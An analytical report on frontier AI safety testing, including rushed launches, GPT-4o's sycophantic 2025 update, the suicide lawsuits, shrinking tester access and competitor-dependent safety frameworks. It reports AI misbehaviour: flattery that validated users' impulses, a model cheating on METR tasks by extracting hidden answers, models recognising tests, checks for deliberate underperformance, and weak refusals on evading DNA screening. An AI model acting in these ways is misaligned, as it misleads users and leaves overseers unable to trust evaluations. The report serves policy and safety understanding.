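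GPT-4o therefore passed, with the highest risk rating OpenAI allowed for a release. Staff had expected this, according to the Post. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested the model after the launch, also thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming (secretly working against its developers). So there is no sign that compressing the tests into a week made OpenAI miss a catastrophic danger.

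More than 100 outside testers looked for faults between early March and late June, and many of them focused on the new voice features. Some of their work therefore came before the hurried week and some after the launch.

None of the four categories covered how months of conversation might affect a lonely or suicidal user. The outside testers did examine self-harm and the risk that people would treat the model as human. During early testing, some users wrote to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example "This is our last day together". OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it would study emotional reliance further.

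### The update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from how OpenAI refined the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

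Suppose a user asks whether to spend his savings on a weak business idea. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, so training can produce flattery even if nobody intends it.

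OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, including changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. No test before deployment measured sycophancy.

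Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns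 about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

### The families' lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines claimed Altman had moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, making proper testing impossible. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would address whether the company had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race".

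The *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC wrote for the Raines contains the fullest version of this claim, which goes well beyond what OpenAI has admitted or the Post reported.

| Claim about the launch | OpenAI's response to the Post | The Post's reporting | The Raines' allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the framework tests | One week, which was enough | One week | One week instead of the months planned |
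| Staff objections | The timing was "squeezed" | Employees complained | Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time |
| Choice of date | No reason given | Leaders chose it, for reasons not given | Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day |

The Raines state at the start of their complaint that they allege everything beyond their own actions "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but did not witness it. This includes their allegations about Altman's motives, which no court has tested yet.

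Edelson PC also accuses OpenAI of weakening its rules on suicide. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. The new rules required the model to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". Edelson PC quotes these rules from OpenAI's documents, but it infers that the company wanted to keep people talking for commercial reasons. OpenAI might also have thought that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person alone.

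The April 2025 update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. His parents' complaint is about features GPT-4o already had, including its memory, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, these complaints also allege that Altman scheduled the launch for the day before Google's event. In June 2026 the family of Alice Carrier, who died at 24, sued too. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes the hurry to a fear of falling behind competitors. Like the Raines' complaint, it quotes the remark about the launch party from the Post's article. Because different complaints rely on the same newspaper report, the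 number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how strong the evidence about Google is.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families could not use strict product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. They would then depend more on proving negligence, and how OpenAI tested GPT-4o would matter a great deal.

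In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) placed twelve of the cases under joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A separate case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because it did not overlap enough with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. His decision did not settle whether OpenAI was at fault, and no trial verdict on the rushed-launch claim was publicly known at the start of December.

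Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar suit in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but they also allege that it moved from one release to the next with too little testing.

### Whether Google was the cause

The launch dates were a day apart, so OpenAI was plausibly thinking about Google. But moving an announcement by a few days doesn't necessarily shorten any test. The case that competition shortened testing would be much stronger if OpenAI had originally planned to launch months later, as the Raines allege. Internal messages about the date could settle this, and the lawsuits may make them public.

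GPT-4o's published ratings met the rule for release in OpenAI's own framework, but the people responsible for safety disagreed about the process. Some felt rushed, and even the representative who defended the tests recalled the team's reaction afterwards as "Let's not do it again". If those who felt rushed had called for more time, as the Raines allege, the launch was an unsafe deployment even though the model passed.

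It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without Google. OpenAI's staff expected the model to pass, so its leaders may simply have been confident. The company may also have had a wider habit of rushing. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid" because of shipping dates. Edelson PC presents this as a revelation that followed the GPT-4o launch, but Saunders had resigned in February 2024, so his experience came from earlier work. If OpenAI habitually rushed, Google's conference is less needed to explain the May date, although competition could have caused the habit. Two senior safety researchers resigned within days of the launch, but their departures don't establish why OpenAI chose the date.

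Even if Google caused the rush, the rush may not have caused the deaths. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to look for the right problem. Edelson PC cites figures from the system card for a later model, GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on longer conversations. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the choice of test mattered, not just the time available. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

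OpenAI also had time to act after the launch. It identified emotional reliance as a subject for study in August 2024, but by April 2025 it still had not made this research part of its pre-release checks. A rush to beat Google in May 2024 can't explain those eight months. It explains even less about later cases, such as that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, almost two years after the launch.

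OpenAI has admitted more about the sycophantic update, but there is less evidence that competition caused it. OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, so the update clearly fell below its standard for how the model should behave. In its account of the decision, OpenAI mentions neither a rival nor a deadline. It describes managers who trusted the numbers over a vague warning, which looks more like overconfidence than a response to competition. But OpenAI wrote that account, and it would be more comfortable admitting to an honest mistake than to a reckless race.

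Commercial pressure may still have played a part. People use a chatbot more if they enjoy it, and some will pay for it. A monopolist would want that too, but competition could strengthen the temptation to please users, because a user who dislikes an honest answer can switch to Gemini or Claude. Showing that this happened would require evidence that OpenAI gave user approval more weight because it was losing users to a rival or feared it would.

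A rule that gave every developer an extra month for testing would have reduced the pressure to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference, but it would not have caught the model's flattery a year later unless it also required a test for flattery.

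## Shorter test periods and late safety reports

OpenAI's week of tests on GPT-4o was short by the company's own earlier standard. In the system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI gave its concern about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

By April 2025 OpenAI was allowing days for safety testing, where it had once allowed months, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes in its headline a tester who was working for OpenAI at the time. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* says the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the company's testing. One of them, who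 was testing the reasoning model o3, said OpenAI wanted to release it faster "because there is more demand for it".

The two figures don't measure the same thing, though. The six months cover everything OpenAI did to study and reduce GPT-4's risks, while the days are the time some testers had with a later model. The length of the testers' access is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI itself worked on that model.

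The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, called its own testing of GPT-4 "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### How long outside testers had

METR has tested several OpenAI models, so its test periods can be compared more closely. METR says it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a copy saved before the final model, one week before the release in February 2025. For o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April, METR had three weeks, again with earlier checkpoints. Swan quotes METR's warning that it did the work "over only three weeks" and that more thorough tests would probably reveal more. In the system card for the two models, OpenAI put METR's work at 15 days, which matches three weeks if OpenAI counted working days.

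METR's warning did not mean that it had less time to test o3 than o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. Many readers took the warning as confirmation that OpenAI was cutting METR's testing time.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is the recent case with the best-documented dates. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, received access 22 days earlier, on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days, received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November.

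In July 2026, some other testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

The table sets these cases beside the developers' safety reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Model | Testing before release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
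| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Six months of safety work of all kinds | On time |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | One week for the framework tests | Twelve weeks late |
| February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | — | Weeks late |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | — | Missing |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | METR had an earlier checkpoint for one week | On time |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Outsiders took part, according to Google | Three weeks late |
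| April 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | — | Published, but brief |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | — | None |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | METR had earlier checkpoints for three weeks; some testers had under a week | On time |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | — | Missing at launch |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | — | Published |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | METR had the final version | — |
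| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute took part | On time |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | SecureBio had access for 22 days | On time |

If the Financial Times' sources are right, testing time at OpenAI fell a great deal between 2023 and early 2025. The dated figures since then are one week, three weeks and 22 days, which show no further fall. But these are only three figures, from two testers who look for different dangers, and the testers who spoke to Axios had a worse experience. Most of the rows are also about OpenAI, so the figures can't establish an industry-wide trend.

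### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as a "preview", advertising that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins". A six-page model card, Google's name for a system card, followed three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the model left preview.

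Google's account fits the second explanation better. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April, before the card appeared, that it had tested the model before release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes Google's policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after general release. Under that policy, the public can use a model for months before the full report is published.

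Sixty British lawmakers accused Google that August of breaking its promise at the Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' risks. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. If the lawmakers' definition is right, Google failed to disclose on time, but that doesn't show that it tested any less.

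OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had passed a risk assessment. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 would have passed too.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes. Futurism quotes a complaint from Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models and wrote down what they found. Marks works for a competitor, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Since xAI had published nothing, nobody outside could settle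 the matter.

xAI later published a safety framework and its first model card. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the framework's test for a model acting against its developers was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK, which in its view has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers more ground, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, manipulation and loss of control.

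OpenAI published its autumn 2026 safety reports on time. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the rollout began according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also came out on launch day. The late and missing reports therefore cluster in the first half of 2025, although competition had not eased by late 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and this may explain some of the improvement.

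### The developers' replies

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. This is plausible, since a program can run thousands of test questions overnight. Outside testers automate too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. This helped METR judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and caught many cases of cheating. But automation speeds up only tests that somebody has already designed, and SecureBio still has virologists question each model by hand.

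A second reply is that successive models differ less than they used to, so a tester who knows the last one needs less time with the next. SecureBio's results support this in terms of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of practical virology and lower on some other biology tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra was hardly more capable than its predecessor, but its first version had lost a layer of protection. SecureBio asked the models to help get dangerous DNA orders past the checks that DNA manufacturers run. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. With the filters on, every version refused every request, so even without the fix an ordinary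 user would probably not have got this help, though someone who found a way past the filters might have.

OpenAI also defended giving testers earlier checkpoints of o3, which it called "basically identical" to the released model. Swan reports that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was "bad practice". In its card, OpenAI says assessors also received the final candidates, but it describes METR's work as covering earlier checkpoints. How much this gap matters depends on what changes between the versions. The two GPT-6.2 variants shared a checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards, yet one refused 2.1% of requests and the other 100%. In that case the late change made the model safer, but a late change could also remove a protection after the testers had finished.

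### What more time would find

Extra time helps most with rare faults. Suppose a tester wants to run a long task 600 times, and the connection to the model allows 120 runs a day. She can finish in five days if she has the connection to herself. If she shares it equally with three other testers, she gets 30 runs a day and has done only 180 after six days. A fault that appears on average once in 300 runs has an 87% chance of showing up at least once in 600 runs, but only a 45% chance in 180. This invented example shows why the usage caps that testers described to Axios can matter as much as the number of days allowed for testing.

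Some dangers also take longer to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of large groups of AI agents working together, very long tasks, and models that remember earlier work. Testers can't observe how a model behaves over a two-week project in six days unless the model works much faster than people do.

Other problems would remain no matter how long the tests lasted. METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

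| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR (2026) considered none of these a robust measurement. Another month of the same tests would have narrowed the intervals but would not have shown which row to believe. METR relied instead on scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

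*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a longer test may just record more good behaviour.

Testers now get better access to models, but their time is still short. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a second version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. A week with this access may well be more useful than three weeks with an earlier checkpoint. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions in response, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers have to "stay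 on their good side." Testers may therefore complain less about a company's deadlines in public than they would in private.

Testers therefore miss more problems when they have less time, especially if their access to the model is poor, but the length of a test alone is a weak measure of safety. None of these accounts describes a model that did serious harm because its testers ran out of time.

### Whether rivalry shortened the tests

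OpenAI probably had no close competitor while it prepared GPT-4. By April 2025 it was competing with Google, Meta and xAI, and its test periods were apparently much shorter than they had been for GPT-4, as one would expect if competition had shortened them.

But OpenAI's automated tests had also improved, its bills had grown, and it was releasing new models far more often. It launched Deep Research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini between February and April 2025, and it could not have spent six months testing each in turn. Rivalry or ordinary revenue pressure may have caused that pace, and the tester who blamed "demand" could have meant either. Unlike with GPT-4o, no one has alleged that a particular rival's launch determined the release date.

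There is more direct evidence that OpenAI may have fallen below its own standard. Swan reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, raised the concern that the company was not keeping a commitment to build specially trained versions of its most advanced models for testing. Testers would train a copy further on, say, biological weapons, then measure how dangerous it becomes in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. Skipping that step would save time and make the results look more reassuring. If Adler is right, OpenAI left out a test it had promised, which matters more than how long the remaining tests took.

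### Testing before the company uses the model

All these test periods end at public release, which may be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outsiders had finished testing a model before staff began using it widely. One said no, another said yes, and a third said yes, but only for certain dangers.

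OpenAI promised in September to give outside assessors access earlier, during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants them to check, among other things, whether its training methods reward deception. Developers would get time to fix faults before the assessors publish, and could ask them to remove passages. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic is also expanding its work with outsiders, amid doubts about how independent the evaluators are and how good their science is.

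annawang proposes a legal minimum instead. A developer would register each new version of a sufficiently advanced model with an auditor, and staff could use it only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, at first 10 days and perhaps eventually 90. No company under the law could then get ahead by cutting the wait. It could still spend the ten days on poor tests.

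## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Safety frameworks are voluntary, so a developer can decide in advance what would release it from its own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that a careless competitor could affect the safeguards on their own models, so readers don't have to infer a competitive motive from launch dates.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of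 deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Models that create a new kind of danger reach the Critical threshold and need safeguards even during development.

Section 4.3 contains the exception. If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

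1. it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. Attackers would mostly use the rival's model, so OpenAI might argue that letting its own rate fall to 90% would change very little. Its filters would still be more protective than the rival's at 90%, but also at 61%. Only the rule against meaningfully increasing the overall risk could rule out a drop that large, and OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningfully". OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met that rule. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which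 the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams undercut each other's safety in turn. The duty to stay more protective would prevent this between two developers that both had OpenAI's clause, because the one with weaker safeguards could not cite the other to justify weakening them further. But every other developer could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

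Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less conspicuous way. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether the safeguards for a launch are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to this step. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without announcing an adjustment, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

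OpenAI listed the clause and its conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied the new version. The clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause since then, and any use that followed the rules would be public. The Preparedness Framework remains in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes it as still "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, while slowing some of its own training, the company promised in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but did not mention the clause.

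### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

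This commitment was never quite unconditional, though many readers thought it was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception for careless rivals grew.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic may do if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
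| 2.0 | October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, while pressing the US government to act |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Go ahead without the stronger future safeguards, which are now recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |

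Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic promises to maintain the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025, including filters and access controls. It now lists security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model among its recommendations for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

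An appendix sets out when Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to hold its own back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and it can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when competition would push hardest against safety.

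In that case Anthropic may proceed, but it must explain why in the Risk Report it now publishes every three to six months. If its justification rests partly on a comparison with other developers' models, the report must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

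Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same reasoning about competitors. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover.

### Why Anthropic changed it

The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told TIME that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing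 development*.

Other reasons had less to do with rivals. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and slower laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest of RAND's own security levels "currently not possible".

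Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, mainly to fix design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could then have complied with the old policy only by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, the strict promise meant that an honest finding could harm the company, and that harm would grow with the advantage a pause gave rivals.

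Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders now expect that safety work will never interfere much with business plans, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism, saying that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself and that the company was responsible for that impression.

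Williams and Freund were hostile to the revision at first but became more favourable. They compare three things Anthropic could have done on reaching a threshold without the required safeguards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise in its policy but used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think dropping the promise removes a warning signal, because a company that stopped training against its own interests would alarm people far more than a report calling the risk high. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate a lone pause would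 instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

### Measuring danger against other models

Other developers besides OpenAI and Anthropic also have policies that refer to competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken collectively. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

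Suppose every company treated a model as dangerous only if it helped an attacker noticeably more than the models already on sale. One company releases a model that helps attackers slightly more than any existing one, a second goes slightly further, and so on. After ten releases, the newest model could be far more dangerous than the first, even though no company had released a model much more dangerous than its competitors'.

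If a company measures a model's danger against a fixed baseline, rivals' newer models can't make a dangerous model count as harmless. OpenAI judges whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its current threshold on new kinds of weapon. Under these thresholds, rivals' models can only affect which safeguards the company applies after it has judged its own model dangerous.

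### The clauses as evidence

A company that writes such a clause evidently expects that strict safeguards might one day put it at too great a disadvantage to a rival without them. The clause is good evidence that the company feels competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that any release has been less safe as a result. In both February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen".

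Anthropic's revision also had more than one cause. Karnofsky's account doesn't link it to any particular rival's launch. Even a monopolist would have struggled with ambiguous tests and with security that RAND considers impossible. But it could have paused without losing customers, and might then have kept the promise.

If unsafe deployment means falling below a developer's own standard, a developer can avoid it by lowering the standard. Suppose Anthropic released a model without the protection from state-backed thieves that its 2025 policy would have required. The release would have breached that policy, unless the company invoked the exception, but it could fully comply with the new one even though the danger would be the same. A reader who compared the system card only with the current framework would find nothing missing. Anthropic does at least publish a log of its changes. Stelling and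 colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat if there is no log.

### The argument from less careful rivals

Behind both policies is an argument that developers often use to justify going ahead. Its strongest version has four premises:

1. A less careful rival will soon release a similar model anyway.
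2. Once it has, another model with better safeguards adds little danger.
3. A developer that holds back loses money, researchers and influence.
4. It would have used them to make AI safer.

If all four are true, holding back may do more harm than good. But the rival's release is rarely certain. OpenAI's clause is fairly strict on this point, because the company must confirm that the rival has already acted. Anthropic's 2026 reasoning relies on a situation that the company considers only likely.

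An example with invented numbers shows that the difference matters. Suppose a careless rival's model alone would create a 2% chance of disaster in a year, a careful developer's model alone 1%, and both together 2.5%.

| What the rival does | Risk if the careful developer releases | Risk if it holds back | Risk removed by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to release | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5 points |
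| 60% likely to release in either case | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.7 points |
| 60% likely, but 90% if the careful developer releases | 2.35% | 1.2% | 1.15 points |

In the last row, holding back removes more than twice as much risk as in the first, because the careful developer's own release is part of what drives the rival. The race models differ on how strongly rivals respond to each other. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. Even so, if the leader waits and the rival is six months behind, everyone gets six months without the danger.

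How much danger another model adds depends on the type of risk. Someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so once a capable and poorly protected model is available, better filters on other models achieve less. But a model that might itself act against people can do additional harm, no matter how careless rivals are. OpenAI's framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misbehaving model, but its adjustment clause applies to both.

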